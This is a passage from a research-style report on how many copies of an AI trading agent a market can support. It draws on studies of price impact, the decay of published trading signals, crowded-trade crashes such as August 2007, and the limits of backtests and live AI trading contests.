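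The Tokyo data also contradicted two well-known theories under which the exponent would vary between stocks with how traders size or split their orders. Researchers still disagree about the cause of the law. Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law*, attribute it to traders splitting their orders together with new offers replacing those already taken.

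The effect of adding copies depends on how the square-root law applies when several traders buy at once. If each order moved the price separately, the price would rise in proportion to the sum of the square roots of the order sizes. If only the combined order mattered, the price would rise in proportion to the square root of the total size. That rise is smaller, but every buyer would face all of it. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 7.7 million large orders in American shares from 2007 to 2010, and the rule based on the combined order fitted the data best. Trading is anonymous, so other traders cannot tell whether a thousand shares come from one fund or ten.

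*Co-impact* is the effect of all traders' combined orders on the price that one trader faces. It is clearest for small orders. A fund that buys a ten-thousandth of a day's volume should barely move the price, yet Bucci and colleagues found that the price still tends to rise while the fund buys, because other funds are buying too. According to *Order flow and price formation* (2021), similar strategies are probably the main reason so many institutions trade the same share on the same day.

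A firm can easily miss the cost of copies. When other traders' orders are unrelated to a fund's own, their effects cancel out on average, and the fund's records look as though it had traded alone. Bucci and colleagues estimate the correlation between different managers' buying and selling at about 0.025, whereas copies acting on the same signal would have a correlation close to 1. A firm that estimated its trading costs before its agent became popular therefore couldn't tell from that estimate how much they would rise.

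### How many copies one signal can support

Suppose an agent finds a share worth 20 basis points (0.2 percent) more than its price. The share's daily volatility is 2 percent, or 200 basis points, and $100 million of it changes hands each day. Each copy buys $100,000 worth, or 0.1 percent of the daily volume, and Y is 1.

One copy moves the price by 200 × √0.001, or about 6.3 basis points, by the time it finishes buying. Its average cost is two thirds of that, about 4.2 basis points, because it bought the earlier shares at lower prices. When n copies buy at the same time, the combined order is n times as large, and each copy's average cost rises to 4.2 × √n basis points.

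| Copies | Average cost (basis points) | Profit per copy | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | $158 | $158 |
| 5 | 9.4 | $106 | $529 |
| 10 | 13.3 | $67 | $667 |
| 20 | 18.9 | $11 | $229 |
| 22 | 19.8 | $2 | $49 |
| 30 | 23.1 | −$31 | −$928 |

Total profit peaks at ten copies. At that point, their combined order moves the price by exactly 20 basis points, so any further shares cost more than they are worth. An eleventh owner would still make money by joining, but the first ten would make less. Total profit falls to zero at about 22 copies, when they are buying only 2.2 percent of the day's volume.

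Unlike in Kyle's market, total profit rises at first, but only because each copy trades so little. A single copy that bought $1 million worth would earn the whole $667. If ten owners each chose the order size that maximized their own profit, they would together buy about $2 million worth and earn only about $19 each. Large orders cost less under the square-root law than under Kyle's straight line, but competition still eliminates most of the profit.

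The figure of 22 copies is sensitive to Y. Using Sato and Kanazawa's average Y for stocks, 0.84, would raise it to 31, and using their average for individual traders, 1.5, would lower it to about 10. Halving the signal to 10 basis points would reduce the figure from 22 to five. The example also ignores the cost of selling the shares later.

Order size is less of a problem, because Bucci and colleagues found that the law holds reasonably well between about 0.1 and 10 percent of daily volume, which covers every row of the table. But the law describes averages over many orders. In their data, the combined order explained only about 0.35 percent of the variation in daily price movements, so 22 copies could easily make or lose money on any given day. Measured impact may also overstate the cost of buying. When a fund buys a share for a good reason, the price might have risen that day anyway, and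 measured impact includes that rise.

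## Whether published trading signals lose their returns, and why

In the Grossman-Stiglitz and Kyle models, a strategy earns each user less as more people adopt it. Hundreds of published trading signals make it possible to test this in real markets. Economists find these signals by searching decades of share prices and company accounts for traits that predicted returns, and once they publish one, anyone can trade on it. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) uses publication as a natural experiment in copying.

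### Returns before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff collected 97 signals from 80 studies. For each signal, they ranked American stocks every month by the relevant trait. They bought the fifth of stocks at the end of the ranking that had tended to do best in the original study, and sold short the fifth at the other end. (A short seller sells borrowed shares and gains if the price falls.) A signal's return is the difference between the two groups' returns, before trading costs.

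| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Regression estimate (original return = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.582% | 100 |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 74 |
| After publication, up to 2013 | 156 months | 0.264% | 42 |

The regression compares each signal with its own earlier returns and gives declines of 26 and 58 percent. The simple averages, which weight the signals differently, imply 31 and 55 percent.

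A signal can do worse on new data even if nobody copies it. Researchers try many candidates and publish the ones with the strongest results, so published returns contain more good luck than bad, and that luck does not carry over to months the researcher had not seen. Choosing a signal or a model because it happens to fit past data is called *overfitting*. Returns between the end of the original sample and publication therefore show roughly what a trader could have earned from the signal before it became widely known.

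Some traders hear of a signal early, from working papers and seminars, and their trades also lower returns in this middle period. The 26 percent decline therefore combines luck with some early copying, and McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper limit on the effect of luck. By the same reasoning, the further decline of 32 percentage points after publication is a lower limit on the effect of newly informed traders.

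This reasoning holds only if nothing else reduced returns at the same time. But trading became cheaper over these decades and hedge funds multiplied, which could have reduced the returns of every signal, published or not. To account for this, McLean and Pontiff also compared each signal's return with the average for all the signals in the same month. By this measure, the decline was 31 percent before publication and 53 percent after it, and the gap narrowed from 32 points to about 23.

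Other changes point to copying. After a signal was published, trading volume rose in the stocks it selected, and short sellers bet more against those it ranked worst. Its returns began to move more closely with those of other published signals and less closely with those of unpublished signals, as would happen if the same traders were now using all the published ones. If the returns had only been a fair reward for risk, publication should not have had these effects, because investors who learned of the reward would still have required it to take the risk.

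Monthly returns in the first 12 months after the original sample ended were about the same as before, although any part due to luck should have vanished immediately. They then fell by more than 0.2 percentage points and stayed near that lower level until two years after publication. They were 0.41 points below the original level in the third year, 0.43 in the fourth and 0.21 in the fifth, and averaged 0.34 below it after that. The delay suggests that early copying caused part of the 26 percent fall, although each yearly estimate rests on little data. Meng and Chen take from these results a half-life of 58 months for signals before AI, but the returns did not decline at the steady rate that a half-life implies.

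How much of the decline is attributed to luck and how much to copying also depends on which signals are in the sample. In a May 2013 draft covering 82 signals, McLean and Pontiff estimated that returns fell by about 10 percent before publication, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by about 35 percent after publication.

### How many signals were real

If most published signals were flukes, they had little real return for copying to reduce. Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued in 2016 that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false, because researchers have tried so many signals. Hou, Xue and Zhang reported in 2020 that only 35 percent of the factors they rebuilt had statistically significant returns. In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023), Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen put the figure at 82.4 percent and showed how each change of method contributed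 to the difference.

A longer sample, 15 more factors and a different way of building portfolios raised the share of factors that replicated from 35 to 55.6 percent. Leaving out factors that the original studies had not found significant raised it to 61.3 percent. The largest increase, to 82.4 percent, came from testing alpha, here the return after adjusting only for exposure to the overall market, instead of the raw return. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a successful replication.

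A standard correction for testing many factors at once lowered the rate to 75.6 percent. Jensen and colleagues replaced it with a Bayesian model, which starts from the assumption that each alpha is zero and moves toward the measured value as evidence accumulates. In the simplest version of such a model,

best estimate of alpha = measured alpha × T / (T + E)

where T is the variance of true alphas across factors and E is the variance of the measurement error. If T is six times E, the best estimate is 86 percent of the measured alpha, and a careful researcher should expect a decline of 14 percent on new data even without copying. The full model also learns from related factors and from 93 countries, so a signal gains credibility if similar signals have worked elsewhere. It brought the rate back to 82.4 percent.

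Jensen and colleagues therefore regard some decline after publication as normal. The decline they observed was somewhat larger than their model predicted, and they could not tell whether copying or data mining caused the excess. Two of them, Kelly and Pedersen, work at AQR, an investment firm that may trade on such factors.

Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, also concluded that most signals were real. They rebuilt 207 published signals and examined each one's t-statistic, which is its average return divided by the likely size of the sampling error. A worthless signal has a t-statistic beyond 2 about once in 20 tries, but beyond 4 only about once in 16,000. Of the 207 signals, 74 had t-statistics above 4. Estimates from three research groups imply that luck accounts for only 10 to 15 percent of the returns in the original studies.

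The estimate from McLean and Pontiff's middle period is much less precise. Chen and Zimmermann point out that the 26 percent decline has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so on that evidence alone, luck could account for anywhere from none to 46 percent of the original return.

Chen and Zimmermann attribute much of the apparent disagreement to confusion over terms. A stricter standard of evidence makes more signals statistically insignificant, but an insignificant signal can still be real. They calculate that Harvey, Liu and Zhu's own estimates imply that fewer than 10 percent of published signals are false. Only about 26 percent of the strategies that Hou, Xue and Zhang tested had been clearly significant in the original papers, so most had no clearly significant result to replicate.

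The same review is relevant to Simonian's worry about false signals. When other researchers mechanically built 18,113 strategies from company accounts, 30 percent had t-statistics above 2, while luck would produce 4.6 percent. Luck can explain only about 15 percent of the strategies that exceeded 2. But the strategies gave tiny companies the same weight as large ones, so many of them would have been expensive to trade.

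Chen and Zimmermann warn that overfitting may be worse outside studies that compare stocks with one another. Those studies use common data and standard methods, whereas published attempts to forecast the return of the whole market replicate poorly. Chen and Zimmermann's figure of 10 to 15 percent is therefore a poor guide to how far an AI agent's test overstates its ability.

### Whether copying caused the rest

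*Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2018) extended the experiment to 241 signals, most of them discovered in American data, in 39 stock markets between 1980 and 2015. In the United States, the average return fell from 0.74 percent a month in the original sample period to 0.47 percent between then and publication, and to 0.29 percent after publication. A regression like McLean and Pontiff's estimated declines from the original period of 38 percent before publication and 62 percent after it. None of the other 38 markets had a reliable decline after publication. The change across those markets ranged from a fall of 19 percent to a rise of 42 percent, depending on how Jacobs and Müller combined them.

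Foreign markets serve as a rough control group. If the signals had weakened everywhere for some common reason, returns should have fallen abroad too. Jacobs and Müller conclude that traders exploited the signals in the United States, but that barriers to investing across borders kept them from doing so as much elsewhere. To make the comparison fairer, they matched signals with similarly high original returns and used only large companies, which are cheaper to trade. With these companies weighted equally, returns after publication fell by 76 to 82 percent in the United States and by 25 to 38 percent in a group of seven large foreign markets. Most of the foreign declines in the matched tests were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

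Jacobs and Müller also argue that even the American decline *before* publication came mainly from trading, because foreign returns did not fall in that period. This inference is weaker because researchers had picked the signals for their success in American data, so luck had done little to inflate the foreign returns in the first place. Luck in the American data would also help explain why original returns were higher there than abroad, where they averaged 0.37 to 0.48 percent a month.

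The foreign results are more useful as a second limit on how much of the original return was luck. After the original samples ended, foreign returns were about two thirds of the original American ones, even though researchers had not selected the signals using data from those markets or years. Luck therefore explains at most about a third of the original return, close to McLean and Pontiff's 26 percent. The further American decline at publication is harder to attribute to luck, but the strength of the evidence depends on how stocks are weighted. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time when all stocks count equally, and 10 percent of the time when larger companies count for more.

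In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) asked why some signals decline more than others. They rebuilt 72 American signals published by 2010 and measured each one's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return divided by the volatility of that return. The ratio fell by an average of 43 percent after publication. They tried to predict each signal's decline from four measures of how easily traders could exploit it, six measures of overfitting, and its publication date.

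Publication date alone explained 30 percent of the variation in the decline, and each later year added about five percentage points to the decline. Either overfitting or copying could explain this pattern, since recent researchers may have searched harder for signals and recent traders may have copied them sooner. The overfitting measures explained about another 15 percent of the variation, and the measures of how easy the signals were to trade added almost nothing once the model included the other variables.

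Falck and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both forces contribute, but their regression cannot determine how much of the average decline each one caused. The regression explains only differences between signals, so it would not detect copying that removed exactly a third of every signal's return. Their measures also record how easy a signal was to trade, not how many people traded it. They observe that performance began to fall about a year and a half before publication, perhaps too quickly for new money to have caused it. But the papers in McLean and Pontiff's sample appeared online about a year before publication on average, so some traders had time to act before publication.

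Varma's *The Emperor Has No Alpha* describes how researchers mechanically searched 29,000 accounting ratios and compared those that had predicted returns with 212 signals from academic journals. Both groups later kept about half of their original returns. Publication cannot directly explain the decline of ratios that no journal had featured. Perhaps luck had inflated the mined ratios' original returns more, while copying reduced the published signals' returns more, and the total declines matched by coincidence. Or professional traders may have searched the same accounts and found the same patterns without reading the journals. Competition would then still be the cause, but keeping a signal secret would protect its owner less than McLean and Pontiff's results suggest.

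### Why a decay curve cannot settle it

Lee (2025), in *Not All Factors Crowd Equally*, tried to identify crowding from the shape of the decline alone. The paper proposed that if traders discover a signal at a steady rate and share a fixed profit, the signal's alpha should follow a hyperbola, falling quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Of eight American factors, momentum (buying recent winners) fitted this curve best. The hyperbola explained 65 percent of the variation in momentum's performance, compared with 61 percent for an exponential curve and 51 percent for a straight line. For value (buying shares that look cheap relative to the company's accounts), the hyperbola explained only 5 percent.

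Lee's September 2026 revision, retitled *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, corrected the underlying model and withdrew much of this interpretation. In the corrected model, as in Kyle's market, the margin on each share is d / (n + 1), where d is the original mispricing and n is the number of traders. If d is 100 and n rises from one to three, the margin falls from 50 to 25. It would fall by the same amount if n stayed at one and d shrank from 100 to 50. Both histories produce the same return curve, so return data can't be used to distinguish crowding from a disappearing opportunity unless someone measures n or d separately.

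The curves also forecast poorly. Assuming that a factor's 36-month Sharpe ratio would stay at its latest value gave smaller errors than the hyperbola for all eight factors, partly because a 36-month measure changes little from one month to the next. For two of the factors, the best-fitting hyperbola showed no decline.

*Predicting Factor Decay* (2026) addresses when signals fail rather than why. It measures how well the past returns of one well-known factor predict the returns of another, across 30 pairings. In seven of them, this predictive power declined roughly exponentially. The declines were concentrated in predictions of the size factor, the return of small companies minus that of large ones. The paper attributes this to how little money small stocks can absorb, but Lee's objection applies here too, because the same curve could arise without any new traders. More modestly, the paper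 proposes using the fitted curves as a warning that a factor needs closer inspection.

### Telling a flawed test from the effect of copies

Like a published signal, an AI agent can do worse in use because the test overstated what one agent could do or because copies took part of the gain. Suppose an agent scores 100 in testing and 42 once many people use it. Testing one agent on new data, with no copies active, separates the two causes. The difference between 100 and this new score is due to the test's overstatement, and the difference between the new score and 42 is due to the copies.

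| Agent | Original test | One agent, new data | Many copies, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test overstated its ability | 100 | 42 | 42 |
| Copies consumed the gain | 100 | 100 | 42 |
| Both, as with the published signals | 100 | 74 | 42 |

The first agent needs a better test, and limiting the number of copies would not help it. The second agent's test was accurate, and a harder one would reveal no problem. A developer who saw only the first and last columns could not tell the two agents apart.

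On the value curve, the original test estimates v(1), the middle measurement estimates it better, and the last column is v(n). If McLean and Pontiff's estimate is exact, the true v(1) for the published signals is at least 74, and copying removed at least 32 of those points. If luck was only 10 to 15 percent of the original return, as Chen and Zimmermann report, v(1) was between 85 and 90, and copying and other changes in the market removed 43 to 48 points. Allowing for the standard error of the middle measurement widens the range for the loss to between 12 and 58 points.

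The separation works only if the developer fixes the agent before the new data arrive and reports the result even if it is disappointing. Choosing the best of several agents on the new data would let luck inflate the result again. No copies should be active during the middle measurement, including similar agents that rivals have built from the same data. If some are, the middle figure will be too low and the test will appear to have overstated the agent's value by more than it did, just as early copying inflated the 26 percent.

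The market can also change between the middle measurement and widespread use. McLean and Pontiff's three periods follow one another over decades, so the last decline includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. Running one agent and many copies during the same period, in separate but similar markets, would avoid this problem. Jacobs and Müller's foreign markets come close to this comparison, but they differ from the United States in more than the number of copiers.

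The estimate is also imprecise. Even with an average of 56 months of data on each of 97 signals, the standard error was 10 points. A few weeks of live trading by one agent would provide very little evidence of whether its test had been accurate.

### Which signals lose most

Signals that are cheap to exploit tend to earn less after publication. McLean and Pontiff found lower post-publication returns for signals concentrated in large, easily traded stocks, and higher returns for signals in stocks with large price swings that a trader cannot hedge. Jacobs and Müller found the same general pattern in the United States and abroad. In Falck and colleagues' sample, signals that relied on larger companies also lost a greater proportion of their Sharpe ratio. But company size does not explain all of the decline, since Jacobs and Müller's American signals lost about 62 percent across all stocks and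 66 percent when they used only large ones.

The most profitable signals also lost the most. In McLean and Pontiff's data, a signal whose original return was one standard deviation (0.395 points a month) above average lost 0.21 points a month more than an average signal between the end of its sample and publication. Large profits attract copiers, but unusually large measured profits are also more likely to be partly luck, so this pattern alone does not separate the two causes.

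Signals that are easy to work out would plausibly decay fastest, and some evidence supports this. In McLean and Pontiff's sample, signals built only from prices and trading volumes had the highest returns before publication and the largest declines afterward, although the difference in declines was not statistically reliable. Signals that compare a company's price with its accounts lost significantly less. Lee had suggested that this is because "buy recent winners" means much the same to everyone, while investors disagree about which shares are cheap and so do not all buy the same shares. However, Lee had sorted the factors partly by how well the curve fitted them, and the revision rejects that procedure. Momentum is also an awkward example, because its returns rose in the years after its publication in 1993 and fell only later.

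Simplicity seems to help a signal keep its performance after publication. In Falck and colleagues' regression, signals that took no more than two operations to calculate kept about 92 percent of their Sharpe ratio, while more complicated ones kept 43 percent. A simple formula should be easier to copy, but it also gives a researcher fewer ways to fit past data by accident, and the second effect appears to have been larger in this sample. Newer signals also tend to be more complicated, so part of the difference may come from their later publication dates.

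Few signals disappeared altogether, and more than five years after publication the average one still had about 42 percent of its original return. Some of that return probably survives because the stocks are expensive to trade or risky to hold, and anyone who tries to collect it faces the same expense or risk.

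## What crowded positions do to returns and risk

Average returns fell after publication, but crowding also changes how widely returns vary around the average. In a crowded trade, one trader who sells in a hurry lowers the value of everyone's holdings, which may force others to sell too. A strategy can therefore earn a steady profit for years and lose much of it in three days. A test will miss this risk if it runs only one agent or reports only average profit.

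### Measuring a crowd

The simplest way to measure crowding is to count how many investors own the same shares. Chincarini, Lazo Paz and Moneta (2023) distinguish crowding from herding, in which investors merely trade in the same direction. Crowding also depends on how easily a share trades, since a hundred owners can sell more easily in a busy market than in a quiet one. In the paper's data, the number of investing institutions rose from about 400 in 1980 to more than 4,000 in 2020, while the number of listed companies fell from 5,756 in the late 1990s to 2,386.

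Researchers can also use short interest, the number of shares that short sellers have borrowed and sold. But both measures are incomplete, because hedge funds also borrow money and trade derivatives in ways outsiders cannot see.

Lou and Polk (2022), in *Comomentum*, instead measured momentum trading by its effect on prices. Momentum traders buy the past year's winning stocks and sell short the losers. If many of them trade at once, the winners rise and fall together even when the companies have little in common. Each month, Lou and Polk took the tenth of American stocks with the highest returns over the past year and the tenth with the lowest. They removed the part of each stock's weekly returns that its industry, the overall market, company size and value could explain. Comomentum is the average correlation between each stock's remaining returns and those of the other stocks in its group.

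Comomentum averaged 0.092 between 1965 and 2011 and ranged from 0.037 to 0.241. It tended to be higher after momentum strategies had performed well, when institutions owned more of the winning stocks and when hedge funds managed more money. It also rose with a measure that combines hedge funds' holdings and short interest, so the different methods seem to detect much the same crowding.

### What a large momentum crowd predicts

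Lou and Polk sorted the months into fifths by comomentum, after adjusting for recent market returns and volatility, and followed the momentum strategy for four years from each month.

| Momentum strategy's later results | After the lowest comomentum | After the highest comomentum |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return, first year | 0.88% | −0.18% |
| Average monthly return, second year | 0.24% | −0.84% |
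| Average monthly return, third and fourth years | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Days with a loss of more than 1%, first three months | 8.4% | 22.5% |
| Weeks with a loss of more than 5%, first six months | 2.1% | 10.4% |

The strategy returned about 25 percentage points less over the first two years after the most crowded months. Large weekly losses were also about five times as common.

The timing suggests that the crowd had pushed prices too far. In the most crowded months, the strategy's cumulative return, counted from the start of the year used to pick the stocks, reached 267 percent before falling to 192 percent. The strategy ended up with a similar return after the least crowded months, so the news about the companies had probably been about equally good in both cases.

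Two results suggest that crowding causes this pattern, rather than some hidden risk unrelated to the number of traders. Comomentum predicted nothing between 1927 and 1964, when institutions held little of the stock market. In later data, the gap in monthly returns was 1.42 percentage points for stocks that institutions owned heavily and 0.54 for the others. Lou and Polk accept that these tests do not rule out every explanation based on risk.

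The evidence on crashes is less settled. In the December 2025 version of the paper on factor decay, Lee found that crowded reversal factors, which bet that recent price movements will reverse, were 1.7 to 1.8 times as likely to crash. Crowded momentum was only 0.38 times as likely to crash, which conflicts with Lou and Polk. But Lee inferred crowding from the shape of a factor's returns, and the paper's later revision showed that returns alone cannot identify crowding. *Can Competition Increase Profits in Factor Investing?* (DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal, 2024) cites one study that links hedge funds' extreme losses to crowding and another that doubts crowding alone causes them.

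### Trading without knowing how many others are

Stein (2009), in *Presidential Address*, explained why sophisticated traders might push a price past its correct value. Many strategies are "unanchored", meaning they are not based on an estimate of what the share is worth. A trader who follows one cannot tell how many others are entering the same trade at that moment, and so does not know what this report calls n.

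Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110, but the price has risen only to $104. A trader who has worked out the new value knows that $6 of the gain is left and will stop buying at $110. A momentum trader knows only that the price has gone up and that such rises have usually continued. If other momentum traders push the price to $112, this trader sees another reason to buy.

Suppose each copy of a momentum agent buys one block of shares, and each block raises the price by $1. The price later settles at $110.

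| Copies buying | Price when they finish | Average profit per share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $107 | $4.50 |
| 6 | $110 | $3.00 |
| 12 | $116 | $0 |
| 18 | $122 | −$3.00 |

If six copies always buy, the price ends up exactly right. If three or nine buy with equal probability, the average is still six, but the price is wrong by $3 every time and the copies' average combined profit is a quarter lower. A developer who knew only the average number of copies would overestimate their profit and miss the extra volatility.

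Lou and Polk's results for value investing support Stein's distinction. Value traders buy shares that look cheap, and their buying makes those shares look less cheap, so they can tell from the price when to stop. When Lou and Polk built a similar measure for value stocks, high readings predicted higher returns, by 1.17 percentage points a month over the next two years. A study by Baltas, summarized in Quantpedia's *The Impact of Crowding on Alternative Risk Premiums*, also found that momentum-like strategies tend to do worse after crowded periods, while strategies that bet on prices converging do not.

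Telling each agent how many others are active might not be enough to prevent the harm from crowding. In Lou and Polk's theoretical model, momentum traders destabilize prices more when they have only a rough idea of how much money is following the strategy. But they still destabilize prices when they know the exact amount, because they don't cut back enough to offset an unusually large crowd.

### August 2007

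Stein's other concern was *leverage*, the use of borrowed money to hold larger positions. When traders decide how much to borrow, they consider their own risk of being forced to sell, but not the losses their sale would impose on others holding the same positions. They therefore borrow more than is best for the group, which makes a crash more likely.

During the week of August 6, 2007, some of the most consistently profitable quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares with statistical models, suffered their worst losses ever. The press reported losses of 5 to 30 percent for the month so far. Most of the funds held equal amounts of shares long and short so that market-wide movements would not affect them.

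Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. With $2 in positions for each $1 of capital, the ordinary American limit, its average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.57 percent in 1998 and 0.13 percent in 2007. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline partly to growing competition.

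By 2006, a fund would have needed almost $8 in positions for each $1 of capital to earn what the strategy had earned in 1998. Competition therefore also raised risk indirectly, because shrinking profits gave owners a reason to borrow more. The table applies that leverage to the simulated strategy.

| Day | Return at 2:1 leverage | Return at 8:1 leverage | What remains of $100 at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
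| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95 |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | $85 |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | $75 |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | $93 |

The three days of losses erased more than 50 days of average gains. But the US stock market as a whole rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so ordinary market news does not explain the losses.

Khandani and Lo propose that the August 2007 losses at quantitative hedge funds began when at least one large fund had to close its stock positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. It sold the shares it owned and bought back those it had sold short. This lowered the price of the first group and raised the price of the second, so every fund with similar positions lost money on both. Many of those funds then reduced their own positions, either out of caution or because their lenders required it.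 Each fund's decision was prudent, but together the decisions caused further losses.

The funds held similar positions without copying one another directly. They had searched the same historical data for patterns, and many used the same commercial software to control risk. Agents with separate owners could become alike in much the same way if they are built on the same model.

Friday's rebound is the best evidence for a forced sale. If investors had learned that the shares were worth less, prices would have stayed down. A fund that kept its positions recovered most of its losses, but one that sold on Thursday did not. A strategy's average return over the week is therefore a poor guide to what its users earned, because that depended on whether they could keep their positions until Friday.

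The same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's default caused huge losses at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007 more money was invested in such strategies, with more leverage, and that more of the firms using them also held bonds and loans. Losses on credit could then force a firm to sell its shares.

They called their account tentative. Their 2011 follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, used records of individual trades and placed the start of the selling earlier. Their simulations suggested a brief round of forced selling on the morning of August 1 and a longer one on August 6. They also concluded that traders who normally take the other side of such orders had pulled back starting on August 8, which would have made each sale move prices further.

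### Later losses in crowded trades

Quantitative funds lost money more slowly in the summer of 2025. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that quantitative stock funds ended July down about 2 percent. Qube Research & Technologies' main fund lost 4.5 percent that month. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) found that several factors, including momentum and profitability, moved together in unusual ways, especially among stocks that many traders had sold short. MSCI considers it plausible that funds were leaving crowded positions.

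In October 2025, crowded momentum trades in technology shares, gold and cryptocurrency reversed. Hedgeweek's *Market reversals hit quant hedge funds* reported that quantitative funds had lost 1.7 percent so far that month, while funds that choose shares by human judgment were roughly flat. A larger reversal followed in the summer of 2026, when investors sold AI-related shares. *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (Mackenzie and Cooper) reported that quantitative funds' gains for the year fell from 14.4 percent on June 22 to 10.8 percent in early July. According to Institutional Investor, a group of popular hedge-fund holdings that Goldman Sachs tracks fell 10.6 percent.

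These reports give stronger evidence that the losses happened than of what caused them. Banks that serve hedge funds can see many of the funds' positions, but none of the reports traces the losses to a particular sale. Investors may also have changed their minds about what AI companies were worth.

### When the whole industry grows

Crowding can also lower returns gradually, without a crash. In *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015) studied 3,126 actively managed American stock funds between 1979 and 2011. As the industry grew, each fund found it harder to beat its benchmark, the index against which investors judge it. The effect was stronger for funds that traded often or held small companies, which is consistent with price impact. A fund's own growth also seemed to hurt its performance, but after correcting for statistical biases, the researchers could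 not distinguish that effect from zero.

Pástor and colleagues define a fund's skill as the excess return it would earn on its first dollar if no other funds existed. This is very close to v(1), the isolated score. By their estimate, the average fund's skill rose from 0.24 percent a month in 1979 to 0.42 percent in 2011, but actual performance showed no upward trend. Funds became better at finding underpriced shares, but they were competing with rivals that had also improved.

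No one has observed a fund without rivals, so these skill figures are extrapolations. They depend on how much of each fund's decline the researchers attribute to the industry's growth, and other things also changed over those three decades. But the pattern within funds fits their explanation. Performance typically worsened as a fund aged, and the decline disappeared once they accounted for the size of the industry. Funds up to three years old also outperformed those more than ten years old by 0.9 percent a year before fees.

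### Traders who lower one another's costs

Adding traders does not always lower profits, because their orders can partly offset each other. If one strategy requires selling 100,000 shares of a company while another requires buying 80,000, only the remaining 20,000 shares need another buyer. Under the square-root law, price impact grows with the square root of order size, so selling 20,000 shares moves the price only about 45 percent as far as selling 100,000.

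DeMiguel and colleagues first measured this effect for a single investor who used 18 factors. Trading them together instead of separately cut price-impact costs by 16 percent and raised annual profit by 22 percent. It also raised *capacity*, the amount the investor could invest before trading costs used up all the profit, from $239 billion to $345 billion.

They then modeled two groups of competing investors. One group traded on the investment factor, which ranks companies by how fast their assets grow, and the other traded on profitability. When no one traded on profitability, the investment strategy had a capacity of about $16 billion. A lone investor would do best to use about half of that. As more investors joined the group, their total investment approached $16 billion and their combined profit fell toward zero.

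Competitors in the other group had the opposite effect. Ten investors trading on profitability raised the investment factor's capacity by 68 percent and its maximum combined profit by 143 percent. DeMiguel and colleagues suggest that such offsetting trades help explain why large investment firms report much lower trading costs than academic studies estimate.

The figures come from a model fitted to market data and apply to one pair of factors in ordinary trading. They don't cover a crisis, when a fund that needs cash may have to close all its positions at once. For AI agents, the benefit depends on having different strategies. Ten copies that trade on profitability can help an agent that trades on investment, but ten more copies of the investment agent would mostly place the same orders and raise its trading costs.

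## What tests of AI trading agents leave out

Developers test AI trading agents mainly on past prices and in live contests with small accounts. Both can show how well one agent trades on its own. But they leave out the price impact the agent would have if it managed more money, the other people who would run the same model, and the effect of all their trades on the next model's training data.

### Past prices and live contests

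A *backtest* runs a strategy through historical prices and calculates what it would have earned. It tests every agent in the same market, covers many years quickly and can subtract an assumed cost for each trade. But a language model may have been trained on text about the period being tested, as when a model is asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Its score may then reflect memory more than skill, a problem known as *look-ahead bias*.

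Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, avoided look-ahead bias by using a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021. They gave it headlines about 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024 and asked whether each was good or bad news for the company's share price. Their simulated portfolio bought shares with good news and sold short those with bad news. This method works well for an old model, but very little market history follows a new model's training cutoff.

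A backtest's score also depends on which price changes it counts. For headlines released overnight, the portfolio's positions matched the market's first reaction on 93 percent of days. An ordinary investor could not have profited from that reaction, because it was over by the time the market opened. In trading after the open, the portfolio made money on only 58 percent of days. The 93 percent figure measures how well the model interprets news, while the 58 percent figure better indicates what a trader could earn from it.

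Live contests remove look-ahead bias, since nobody has data from the future. The AI lab Nof1, which runs a live contest called Alpha Arena, argues in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that fixed tests soon end up in training data, so models can score well by memorizing the answers. In Alpha Arena's first season, six models traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 each. They all received the same prompts and traded for just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the balances when the season ended on November 3, 2025.

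| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

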